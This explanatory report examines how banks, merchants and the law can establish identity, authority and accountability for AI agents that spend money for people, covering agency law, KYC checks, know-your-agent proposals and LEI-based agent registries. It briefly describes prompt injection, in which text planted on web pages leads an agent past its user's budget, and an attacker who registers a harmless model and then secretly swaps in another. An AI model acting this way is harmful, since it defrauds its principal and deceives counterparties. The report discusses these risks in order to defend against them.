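# Identity and accountability for AI agents that transact on people's behalf

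## What it means for software to act for a person

An AI agent is software that does things for somebody, such as browsing websites, sending emails, filling in forms and paying for things. The person or company it acts for is the principal. The company that supplies and runs it is the provider. The counterparty is whoever must decide whether to accept what the agent does, such as a bank, a shop or another agent. Programs have traded shares and managed auction bids for decades, but within limits their programmers set in advance. An agent built on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) takes an instruction in ordinary words and works out the steps itself.

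A counterparty that receives a booking or a payment from software has to find out whose software it is, what that person allowed and who will pay if something goes wrong. Banks, merchants and courts have long dealt with the same problem when one person acts for another, using tools such as identity checks, powers of attorney and payment records. How far those tools work for software began to matter to ordinary consumers in the autumn of 2026, when two large technology companies gave them agents that can spend money.

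### Personal agents in late 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published at launch on 8 September, describes Muse as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. He said that a quarter of them use it daily, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). In the first week, Meta had to get Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise its credit limits.

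The number of set-ups somewhat overstates regular use. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal Meta data from around the start of October, reports that just over 3 million people give Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million use it in some way each week. All of these figures come from Meta. Even the lower ones suggest that many people gave software some access to their money within a month of launch.

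OpenAI's rival product, Dots, also arrived in September, at first for personal subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened it to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought weeks ago, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

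With permission, a Dot fills in website logins saved in the user's password manager, and in the US it can check out through ChatGPT Wallet. The user still approves every purchase, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Muse keeps passwords and card numbers in a separate store that Zuckerberg says Muse cannot read. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) also describes users who had Muse cancel forgotten subscriptions and negotiate an internet bill. Users can also connect their financial accounts through the data company Plaid, which lets Muse see balances, transactions and investments. However, JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from customer accounts, according to Hong (2026) in *You don’t want rogue agents*.

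### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose Mira wants to go to Lisbon and doesn't want to approve every payment. She tells her agent to book the trip within 48 hours, spending at most €800 in total and €500 in any one payment. This instruction is a mandate, and the set of actions it permits is its scope. Her agent leaves the bookings to a flight agent and a hotel agent, which other companies run, and passes some of its authority to each. The path from Mira to her agent and on to the other two is a delegation chain.

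Even this small case can go wrong without anybody cheating. If the flight agent pays €430 and the hotel agent pays €410, each payment is under €500, but the trip costs €840. Unless someone in the chain keeps a running total, the software could break Mira's mandate without anyone noticing.

At the far end of the chain is a hotel in Lisbon that has never heard of Mira. It has a booking request from a piece of software, and four things to find out:

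- Who is this? Identification is a claim to be somebody in particular, and authentication is the check of that claim.
- For whom does it act? This is representation: the link between the hotel agent and Mira.
- May it do this? Authorisation depends on what the principal has allowed, and also on what the counterparty allows on its own premises or website.
- Who answers for it? Accountability settles who must pay, refund or explain when the booking turns out wrong.

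### Why one answer does not supply the others

People often treat these questions as one, partly because in a shop the answer to all of them is usually the customer at the till. Four real disputes show that the questions are separate.

Verifying someone's identity may reveal little about whether they have authority to act for someone else. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, an American case from 2006. CSX, which sold old railcars for scrap, received an email from Albert Arillotta, sent from a real Recovery Express address, and let him take the railcars away. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the firm that CSX had invoiced no longer existed by the time of the lawsuit, so CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. Recovery Express's officers had an interest in the invoiced firm, so the company had let Arillotta use its offices and email, and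 an authentication check on his address would have passed. The judge pointed out that if an address were enough to establish authority, any employee with a company email, "down to the night watchman", could sign the president's contracts.

It can be clear that an agent represents a shopper but unclear whether it is authorised to act, as Amazon's dispute with the makers of shopping agents shows. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted an order that had kept an agent from the AI company Perplexity from buying on Amazon. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) gives their reason, which was that the user accesses the site through the agent. The court left that ruling in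 place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On that reasoning, the agent acts for the shopper. Yet in the same month Amazon blocked another agent, Muse, even though its users had given it permission, and notified them that "unauthorized AI" breaks the site's conditions of use.

A principal can be held to a promise that its agent had no authority to make. In the 1910s Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for live recitals that would show how faithful its recordings were. The human agent who engaged them had authority to promise only fees that depended on each recital's takings. He promised unconditional fees, which were normal in the music business, and the singers knew nothing of his instructions. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917) the court held the company to his promise.

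Finally, even when it is settled who is accountable, a customer may be unable to tell what the principal has authorised. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told a customer that he could have a discount that the airline did not offer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how the airline, though nobody disputed that the chatbot was its own, argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, and even suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline bear the cost, but the decision gave later customers no way to tell which of a chatbot's promises the airline had approved.

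Proposals for checking agents divide the checks differently. Ayers, in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, proposes a scheme called "Know Your Agent", after the know-your-customer checks that banks run on their clients. It has four parts: establishing who and what the agent is, confirming what it may do and for whom, keeping someone accountable for each action, and monitoring its behaviour. The second part combines representation and authorisation. The Amazon dispute is a good reason to keep them separate, since proof that it worked for a real customer did not get Muse access.

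### Principals and human agents in law

Agency law governs how one person acts for another. In the United States, judges developed most of it case by case, and the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the results in "restatements" that courts often follow. The Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees to do so. Money alone does not create agency. In one case that DeMott discusses, a sponsor had given $8,000 to a man who ran a website, and the judges found no agency because the sponsor had no right to control what he published.

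A human agent can commit the principal to a contract with either of two kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. It extends beyond the literal instruction, because no instruction covers everything. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The employer doesn't mention price, and the assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Given the urgency and the lack of direction, the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the expensive courier.

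Apparent authority protects a counterparty who reasonably believes that the human agent has authority, provided that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. CSX failed this test because the only relevant thing Recovery Express had done was issue an email address, which shows some connection with a company but not what its holder may buy. Arillotta's own assurances did not count, since a human agent cannot create apparent authority through his own statements. The singers passed the test because Edison's company had put its agent in a job where people normally promise unconditional fees, so its secret instructions to him did not protect it.

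If Mira sent a human agent to Lisbon with a private limit of €500, but everything she had shown the hotel suggested he could book freely, she might well owe the hotel for a €600 room. Under the American Law Institute's rules, apparent authority can continue even after the principal has ended the agent's actual authority, as long as the counterparty can reasonably believe the agent still has it.

### Why a program counts as an instrument

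None of this applies directly to Mira's agent, because in American law an agent has to be a person. A company qualifies because it can hold rights and owe debts, but a program can do neither. DeMott, writing shortly before the Restatement appeared, therefore classes an "electronic agent" with the typewriter, the calculator and the fax machine, as an instrument of whoever uses it. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook also excludes machines and programs, even when they serve as go-betweens. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, uses the term "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes such an agent as a tool.

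An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who went off on a "frolic" of his own. The user of a program has no such excuse. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences under agency law are those of any other faulty tool. (What Mira could get back, and from whom, depends on payment and consumer rules as well.)

This result is convenient for counterparties, since there is always a person or company behind the software, but it fits less well with what the software now does. DeMott had in mind programs that act within constraints written into them, whereas the possible actions of an agent built on a language model have, as Desai and Riedl put it, no discrete limits. Unlike a typewriter, such an agent can make choices, such as which courier to use. A court can judge the assistant who picked FedEx by asking what he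 reasonably believed his employer wanted. There is no accepted way to ask that about a program, and the instrument view offers no other standard for judging a choice that was within the instructions but foolish.

One response is to make software a legal person. Samir Chopra and Laurence White concluded in 2011 that the law would eventually need to do this as agents grew more independent. Desai and Riedl think this is a mistake, because legal personhood could bring liability shields that let companies avoid responsibility by blaming their software, as Air Canada tried to do. They would rather use agency law as a list of harms to prevent and have engineers build the limits into the systems. Their position is stronger on accountability, because an agent with no money of its own cannot pay damages. But their approach depends on engineers building those limits, and a counterparty cannot see from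 outside whether they have.

Providers such as Meta and OpenAI are companies, so they could in principle be agents in the legal sense. That depends on whether a provider has agreed, in its contract with the user, to act for the user under the user's control. The same distinction between software and company applies along the delegation chain. The American Law Institute defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints, so the flight agent in Mira's case, which is software, is not a subagent, though the company that runs it might be.

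### Signatures and access tokens

If Mira's software is her instrument, the hotel in Lisbon still has to establish that the software is hers and that she set the limits it presents. The hotel relies mainly on two technical mechanisms to do this.

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. The signer keeps the secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check whether the signature fits the message. If someone changes €500 to €5,000 after the message is signed, the check fails. If Mira signs her mandate, the hotel can confirm that the holder of her secret key approved exactly those limits, and it can keep the signed mandate as evidence. The check does not reveal who holds the key, so the hotel also needs a credential, which is a signed statement from somebody it trusts, perhaps Mira's bank, that the public key is hers.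 A valid signature also does not show that Mira read what she signed.

An access token is a short-lived digital pass. In rough outline, under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, the agent sends Mira to the airline's own login page, where she logs in, sees what access the agent is requesting and agrees. The airline then issues a token to the agent, which attaches it to each later request, and the airline's computers check that the token is still valid and covers the action. The agent never receives Mira's password. In the common form, though, anyone who holds the token can use it, which is why it matters that the token expires soon.

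*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains the risk of pasting a credit card number into an agent's instructions and telling it to stick to a budget. The budget holds only if the model follows that instruction, and text planted on a web page can trick it into doing otherwise (an attack known as prompt injection). The paper proposes that the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit instead. It also proposes a signed credential that names the agent, the person behind it and the permitted actions, so that a counterparty can check all of these before accepting a booking. A login that an agent fills in from a password manager provides much less assurance, because the website receives the same password the user would have typed, and that password allows everything the user's account can do.

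Even the full credential depends on somebody having checked who Mira is. Ayers, who runs the identity verification company Socure, argues that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as that of the person or organisation it represents. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the way signatures work supports his claim. If a thief registers a key in Mira's name, every signature the thief makes with it will pass.

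## Know-your-customer checks applied to agents

A bank that opens an account for Mira has a legal duty to find out who she is and to continue its checks for as long as she keeps the account. This is usually called know your customer, or KYC. Governments require it mainly to fight money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from. Companies that want to check AI agents have borrowed the name and much of the method, although its record with people and companies is mixed.

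### What a bank checks

In the United States, 31 CFR 1020.220, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number, before opening an account. Within a reasonable time after opening it, the bank must verify the customer's identity so that it has "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It can look at a passport or driving licence, or compare the details with a credit agency's records. The bank must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. It must also have procedures for refusing or closing an account when it cannot verify somebody.

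To check a company's identity, a bank reviews documents showing that the company exists and identifies its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Banks had to identify these owners each time a company opened another account until February 2026, when FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, relaxed the requirement. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the order, *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), banks must still identify the owners when a company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the ownership information the bank holds, and whenever the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

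The bank also checks the new customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists. Separate sanctions law requires similar checks for other people and companies that Americans may not deal with. The bank has to confirm or dismiss each possible match.

A neighbouring rule in the eCFR requires banks to monitor accounts for suspicious transactions after they open, and to update the customer's details where the risk justifies it. If a student suddenly receives large transfers from abroad and the bank can't explain them, it may send FinCEN a suspicious activity report. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, as The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) notes.

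When any of these steps fails, the authorities mostly punish the bank. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over money laundering and faced more than $3 billion in penalties and a cap on its assets. According to The Regulatory Review, the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years, even though its programme remained adequate on paper.

Criminal prosecutions are rare, and investigations take so long that executives have time to change jobs, according to *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, a Maryland Today article about Peter Reuter's research. A bank's caution can also harm customers. The article describes Alida, a retiree whose bank closed her account after someone deposited a $10,000 cheque in her name. She was a victim of identity theft, but it took her 16 months to clear her record, and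 the bank never explained what it had done.

### How well identity checks work

The most direct evidence comes from *Global Shell Games*, for which Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants seeking shell companies, which do no real business but can still hold a bank account. International rules require that the authorities be able to trace such a company to its real owner, so in practice the seller has to collect proof of identity. The team made 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 sellers in 182 countries. They randomly varied whether each email appeared to come from an ordinary customer or from one with signs of corruption or links to terrorism, to measure how much the apparent risk affected sellers' responses.

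In 22% of replies, sellers asked for no identity documents. In roughly another 26%, they would accept an uncertified copy, which brings the share that broke the rules to 48%. Sellers in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Sellers were less likely to answer a customer who looked corrupt, but those who did answer asked for certified documents less often than they asked ordinary customers. Reminding sellers of the rules had no effect, but offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less strict. The replies were only emailed offers, and some sellers might have asked for more documents before setting up a company. Still, in several countries that regulate these sellers, almost all of them asked for identity documents, which suggests that the requirement can work when somebody supervises the sellers.

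That round took place in 2010 and 2011. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Most sellers never replied in either round, so the researchers calculated how many a customer would have to try, on average, to get an untraceable company. It took 11 attempts in the first round and 10 in the second. The share of approaches that received full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers treat the comparison as tentative, since the two groups of sellers were different, but they found no sign that a decade of stricter rules had helped. During that decade several governments had opened public registers of company owners without verifying the entries, and the British register listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

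Banks did not judge risk much better. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, and the amount of money on offer made little difference. *Banking bad?* suggests that banks may just follow routines. The journalists' consortium ICIJ, describing an experiment of this kind, reports that about a third of the replies asking for more documents did not specify that these had to confirm the beneficial owner, so a representative's papers would have been enough. A bank could make the same mistake with an AI agent by checking the agent carefully but never establishing who its principal is.

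### How much crime the checks prevent

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the whole system of controls affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) quotes Pol's figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that crime generates each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

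Pol warns that the data are poor and that his findings cannot be definitive. His $3 trillion is one estimate among many, and the United Nations puts annual laundering at between $800 billion and $2 trillion. But even if the true figure were $800 billion, $3 billion would be less than 0.4% of it.

A stronger objection is that seizures are the wrong measure. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) points to drug traffickers who paid brokers 10–15% to carry cash from the Netherlands to Colombia, when a bank transfer would have cost around 0.5%. If bank controls drove them to use couriers, the controls raised their costs even though no money was seized. The evidence covers only six operations that Dutch police broke up, so it cannot show how many other traffickers were still using banks.

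The number of suspicious activity reports is not a good measure either. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared reports in EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with convictions over the following years. Countries with more reports had more convictions, but the relationship disappeared after controlling for lasting differences between countries and a common trend over time. One explanation is that banks "cry wolf" by reporting almost anything for fear of being fined if they miss something, and the useful reports get lost. Some bank officers call reports made for this reason "defensive reports".

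The newest full review, Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. (The courier fees don't contradict this, since smuggling cash can cost more than a bank transfer without its price rising over time.) The review did find that the system helps the police. Banks' reports often add details or corroboration to cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). Nearly every large American and West European bank has paid fines for violations, with no visible harm to share prices.

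The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, concluded that the effectiveness of those agencies' work against illicit finance is unknown, because they have no overall joint goal and don't collect or assess the information needed to judge it. In April 2026 FinCEN, which regulates KYC in the US, proposed judging banks more by outcomes than by procedures, and reserving enforcement for serious or systemic failures. Checks for agents modeled on current KYC rules would therefore copy a system that FinCEN wants to change.

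### Proposals for knowing the agent

"Know your agent", or KYA, has no settled meaning. The World Economic Forum published a four-part version by Ayers, though the Forum's page attributes the views to him alone. The four parts are an identity check on the software and its provider, a check that traces permissions back to the principal, accountability of both the principal and the provider, and monitoring of the software's behavior.

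*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) sets out five checks and the evidence each requires. Who could perform each check depends largely on who holds that evidence.

| Check | Question | What it examines | Who could perform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | Principal and provider | A bank or identity-checking company |
| Capability | Which model and tools does it use, and how did it do in tests? | Software | The provider, or an outside tester with access |
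| Authority | What may it spend, with whom and from which account? | The principal's mandate | The bank or card company that holds the account |
| Provenance | Which instruction, data and model version led to this action? | Software and the principal's instruction | An auditor or bank, using the provider's logs |
| Recourse | Who can stop the agent, dispute what it did or put it right? | Principal and provider | The bank or shop, before it accepts the agent |

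Gong stresses that capability is different from authority. Mira's agent may be perfectly able to buy a €3,000 first-class ticket that she never allowed.

A bank could do much of the identity and authority checking with information it already has, since it knows Mira and can see the limits on her account. If the principal is a company, its legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for organisations in financial transactions, can help identify it. But the bank cannot see the model running on a provider's servers. It needs the provider's records to check capability and provenance, and the provider has an interest in its agent passing.

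Some proposals would let outsiders vouch for an agent. Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) describes a scheme from the company Billions in which others publish statements about an agent for anyone to look up. Published statements can still be false, as some were in the British register of company owners.

Banks can be fined for careless KYC checks, and even that did not make TD Bank monitor its transactions. Gong's recourse check calls for a contractual remedy or insurance. These could compensate someone after a mistake, but they put less pressure on a provider than the threat of prosecution puts on a bank.

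### The pilots of 2026

Banks and payment companies have started testing parts of these proposals. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot in which agents pay approved invoices. When an agent starts a payment, the billing company Billtrust uses a Visa protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and another company, BILL, completes the payment. The authentication step checks whether the software is an agent that the system knows.

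J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, tested something closer to a full check of authority with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed euros in a Frankfurt account and could request currency trades. Hyundai Card had signed a mandate setting out what the agent could do. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with the mandate. Its own agent could then make the trade, pass the request to a human or refuse it. This initial phase involved only two agents, and the mandate came from a large company that the bank already knew. Checking millions of consumers' agents would be much harder.

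Daly gives no figures from either pilot for fraud caught, errors made, or legitimate agents rejected. The pilots show that companies can connect these checks to real payment systems, but they don't yet show that the checks make payments safer.

The checks may also help honest customers, even if they catch no additional criminals. Lev Brodsky, the technology chief of the payments company FinteqHub, points out in the same article that fraud controls look for signs of automation. A purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks suspicious if the buyer is supposed to be a person, but it is routine for an agent. A bank that can recognise the agent has less reason to block the payment.

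For know-your-customer checks on agents to work widely, different networks have to recognise the same agents. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Know your agent'* that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced in September that they had begun work on a common framework, through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank.

### Whether checking the person is enough

Suppose Mira's bank has verified her identity and approved her agent. A month later the provider replaces the agent's underlying model. Mira is the same person and her €500 limit still applies, but the new model may be easier to trick with text planted on a hotel's website. Should the bank have to check the agent again?

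One position is that a bank should not have to inspect the agent itself, because it already knows who is accountable. This fits the view in agency law that a program is its user's instrument. Banks don't inspect a customer's web browser or accounting software before accepting a payment, and inspecting every version of every agent would add to compliance costs that are already very high. Approving a particular version might also give false comfort. In an April 2026 note that Gordon cites, the International Monetary Fund observes that an agent can give different answers to the same prompt, so even an unchanged agent that passed a test may later behave differently.

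Gong takes the opposite position. He wants testing, monitoring and version control to continue for as long as an agent is in use, because updating its model or changing its tools can change the risk even when the spending limits stay the same.

The disagreement depends on what kind of failure the check is meant to prevent. KYC is designed for cases where the customer may be the criminal. If a thief tries to open an account in Mira's name, a proper identity check may stop the thief, and testing the model would not. But if someone hijacks Mira's agent through prompt injection, Mira is the victim. Her identity is genuine, so the bank learns nothing about the attack by verifying it again. The check doesn't prevent the loss, though knowing who she is may help decide who pays for it.

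Scale also favours Gong's position. A change in one customer's habits affects one account at the bank, but when a provider updates an agent with millions of users, all of them may acquire the same weakness on the same day, and checking each user individually would not reveal it.

Checking the person is necessary but not enough. Banks and shops are badly placed to test models, but the provider can test each new version and tell banks when it makes a significant change. The bank can keep monitoring payments and apply limits that hold whatever the model does. FinCEN's February order offers a sensible pattern for repeat checks, because it requires a bank to recheck a company's owners when new facts cast doubt on the old information. Similarly, a new model, a new set of tools or an unexplained change in spending could trigger a fresh check on an agent.

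This arrangement still depends on providers to report their updates honestly and test them thoroughly. The shell-company experiments give little reason to expect them to do so without supervision.

### What regulators have said

PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised the same two concerns. They wanted financial institutions to remain accountable for the agents they deploy, and they wanted a way to determine whether a customer's agent has authority to move money or make financial decisions.

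The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, is also considering ongoing checks. In its 2026 consultation on responsible AI adoption, the Board proposes that firms manage AI systems throughout their life cycle and asks whether its proposed practices can deal with agents, according to Gong.

As of July 2026, the American rule on opening accounts has no provision for software that acts for a customer. The closest provision applies when a bank can't otherwise verify a company opening an account. The bank may then have to obtain information about the individuals with authority over the account, including those who can sign for it. An agent that can make payments does some of what a signatory does, but it is not an individual and has no date of birth or passport to check.

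The rule also limits how far a bank can depend on a provider's checks. A bank may rely on another financial institution to identify a customer they share if this is reasonable, if a federal regulator supervises that institution, and if the institution certifies every year that it has an anti-money-laundering programme. An AI provider that is not a regulated financial institution does not qualify, so the bank can't simply accept its assurance that it has checked Mira. Even if Congress or the regulators extended the provision to AI companies, a yearly certificate would not suit software that can change several times a year.

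## Identifiers and registries for agents

When a bank checks Mira and the company behind her agent, it keeps the result in its own files. A hotel in Lisbon can use that result only if the hotel and the bank use the same identifier for the same party. Finance has had a shared identifier for companies since 2012, called the legal entity identifier (LEI). Several proposals for registering agents build on the LEI or resemble it.

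### Why companies have a code

During the 2008 financial crisis, neither firms nor regulators could accurately assess exposure to troubled companies, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Milestone Reached for the Global Initiative to Establish a Legal Entity Identifier* (2012). A bank might have lent to one part of a group and traded with another, each recorded under a slightly different name in a different database. The industry had repeatedly failed to agree on a common identifier. The G20 governments then asked the Financial Stability Board to coordinate the work, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for one in 2012.

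The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit founded under Swiss law in 2014, runs the LEI system, according to GLEIF's *ISO 17442 the LEI code structure*. It accredits other organisations, including Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange, to issue the codes. The rules of LEI ROC, the committee of public authorities that oversees the system, allow only the organisation being identified or its authorised representative to apply for a code.

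ISO's *Financial services — Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)* (2012) specifies the record behind each code. The record contains the company's official name, its business register number, its headquarters and legal addresses, and the dates when the issuer assigned the code and last updated the details. If another company has taken it over, the record also contains the buyer's code.

Since 2017 companies have also reported their direct and ultimate parents, meaning the organisations whose accounts include the company's own. According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), 89% of registered organisations report having no direct parent. A firm that Mira owned personally could truthfully report the same, so the record often won't reveal the beneficial owners whom a bank has to identify.

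### What the check digits catch

The code itself contains no information about the company. It has 18 letters or digits, followed by two check digits that let a computer catch typing errors. ISO's standard demonstrates the test on the code F50EOCWSQFAUVO9Q8Z97. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, and leave the digits alone. F becomes 15, the 5 and the 0 stay, E becomes 14, and so on, until the code has turned into one long number:

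1550142412322826151030312492683597

The code is valid if dividing this number by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. Most calculators can't hold 34 digits, but the division also works in pieces:

- The first nine digits, 155014241, leave a remainder of 93.
- Put 93 in front of the next seven digits to get 932322826, which leaves 51.
- Put 51 in front of the next seven to get 511510303, which leaves 9.
- Put 9 in front of the next seven to get 91249268, which leaves 10.
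- Put 10 in front of the last four to get 103597, which is 97 × 1,068 + 1.

The final remainder is 1, so the code passes. If a clerk types 3 instead of the 8 near the end, the remainder is 53 and the code fails. Because 97 is prime, the test catches any single digit mistyped as another.

The check digits in a Legal Entity Identifier offer no protection against fraud, because a forger can calculate them for an invented code as easily as an issuer can. Looking the code up in GLEIF's public index would show that it was invented, but the forger could instead copy a real company's code from the same index.

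### How current the records are

A company is supposed to renew its code every year, and the issuer then checks the details again. Many companies don't bother. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) counts 3,416,672 codes in August 2026, of which 1,195,418, or 35%, had lapsed. A lapsed code still identifies the same company, but the details may be out of date. (GLEIF also reports 3,157,150 "active" entities. That figure includes companies whose codes have lapsed.)

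Renewal rates vary widely by country. In the second quarter of 2026, about 90% of Japanese codes were renewed, compared with 2% of Chinese codes. Yet GLEIF's average data quality score in August was 99.99 out of 100, which suggests that the score mostly measures whether records are filled in according to the rules.

The issuers check what companies tell them. Public sources fully confirm the names and addresses in about 88% of records, but only 51% of links to a direct parent that has its own code. Most of the remaining links rely on what the company reported. Anyone can challenge a record, and of the 3,990 challenges that GLEIF's issuers closed in August, 2,750 led to a change.

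A register of agents would go out of date even faster, because a provider can change its software several times a year.

### Proving who acts for a company

Anyone can copy an LEI, so quoting one proves nothing about the person quoting it. GLEIF addresses this with the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a chain of digitally signed credentials. GLEIF authorises qualified issuers, which give a company a credential tied to its LEI. Further credentials name people and their roles in that company.

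The company certifies only some of these people itself. For official posts such as chief financial officer, GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires a qualified issuer to provide the credential. For less formal roles, such as dealing with one supplier, the company can issue its own. A counterparty checks the signatures one by one until it reaches GLEIF's.

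GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper that does not represent the foundation's official position, proposes adding agents to the end of this chain. A company's chief financial officer would sign an "Agent Mandate Credential" for its treasury agent. When the agent requested a payment, the payment company would check the whole chain, from the agent to the officer who authorised it to the officer's company. The agent's identifier would derive from the officer's own, so it would always be tied to a person.

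The working paper describes two pilot concepts but no results. The credential has no agreed format yet, and payment companies have no standard way to read one. The closest thing to a trial is Agent-Anchor, a prototype that a team built at a hackathon run by GLEIF. It lets a customer check during a call or chat that an agent comes from the company it names. Kech (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, stresses that it is not a deployed product, although he runs GLEIF and has an interest in the idea.

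*AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026), a draft that no standards body has endorsed, proposes putting an LEI in an agent's identity record to identify its owner. A bank that looked up the code would learn that the company exists and that the issuer of the agent's record had named it as owner, but not whether the company had agreed. With a vLEI, the company must hold a signed credential bound to that particular agent, and role credentials can show which person authorised it.

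### Why Mira cannot have an LEI

None of this helps Mira directly, because she isn't a company. The 2012 standard excluded individuals. Regulators made an exception in 2015 for people acting in business, and the 2020 edition excludes only those acting "in a private or non-professional capacity", as Mayer Brown (2022) explains. If Mira were a self-employed architect, she might get a code for her practice, but not for booking a holiday.

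She could also hold a role credential as an employee, which would let her agent prove that it acts for her employer. That is no use for a private trip and could cause trouble if the hotel billed her employer by mistake.

The hotel could check the agent's provider. With a credential linking the agent to Meta or OpenAI, it would at least know whom to contact if the agent misbehaves. GLEIF publishes companies' names and addresses in a worldwide index, but doing the same for every private customer would hardly be acceptable. For consumers, the LEI therefore covers only the company that runs the agent, and the link to the principal has to come from somewhere else, such as Mira's bank or a government identity scheme.

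### Registers built for agents

Other researchers start from the agent itself. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an early proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier, along with information that others could look up before dealing with it. Later designs differ mostly in who keeps the record and how far outsiders can trust it.

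Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, want to do without a central registrar, on the grounds that agents can copy themselves and disappear too fast for one to keep up. They use decentralised identifiers, which a computer creates from a public key. Whoever holds the matching secret key controls the identifier. Their record, which a blockchain would store, has four layers:

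- **Algorithmic fingerprint:** where the model came from, and a hash of it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it comes out different if anyone alters the file.
- **Behavioural fingerprint:** measurements of how the agent performs over time.
- **Cryptographic identity:** the decentralised identifier.
- **Delegation:** a signed, time-limited link to the human who is responsible for the agent.

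Anyone can create such an identifier for free, so having one proves only that the agent's operator holds a key. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers will register large numbers of agents and copy models at almost no cost. They worry especially about an attacker who registers a harmless model, builds up a good reputation and then secretly runs a different one. The hash alone can't reveal the switch, because it describes the registered file, and a counterparty can't see which file is running. Special hardware could help prove which one is running, but the design leaves it out to work on ordinary machines.

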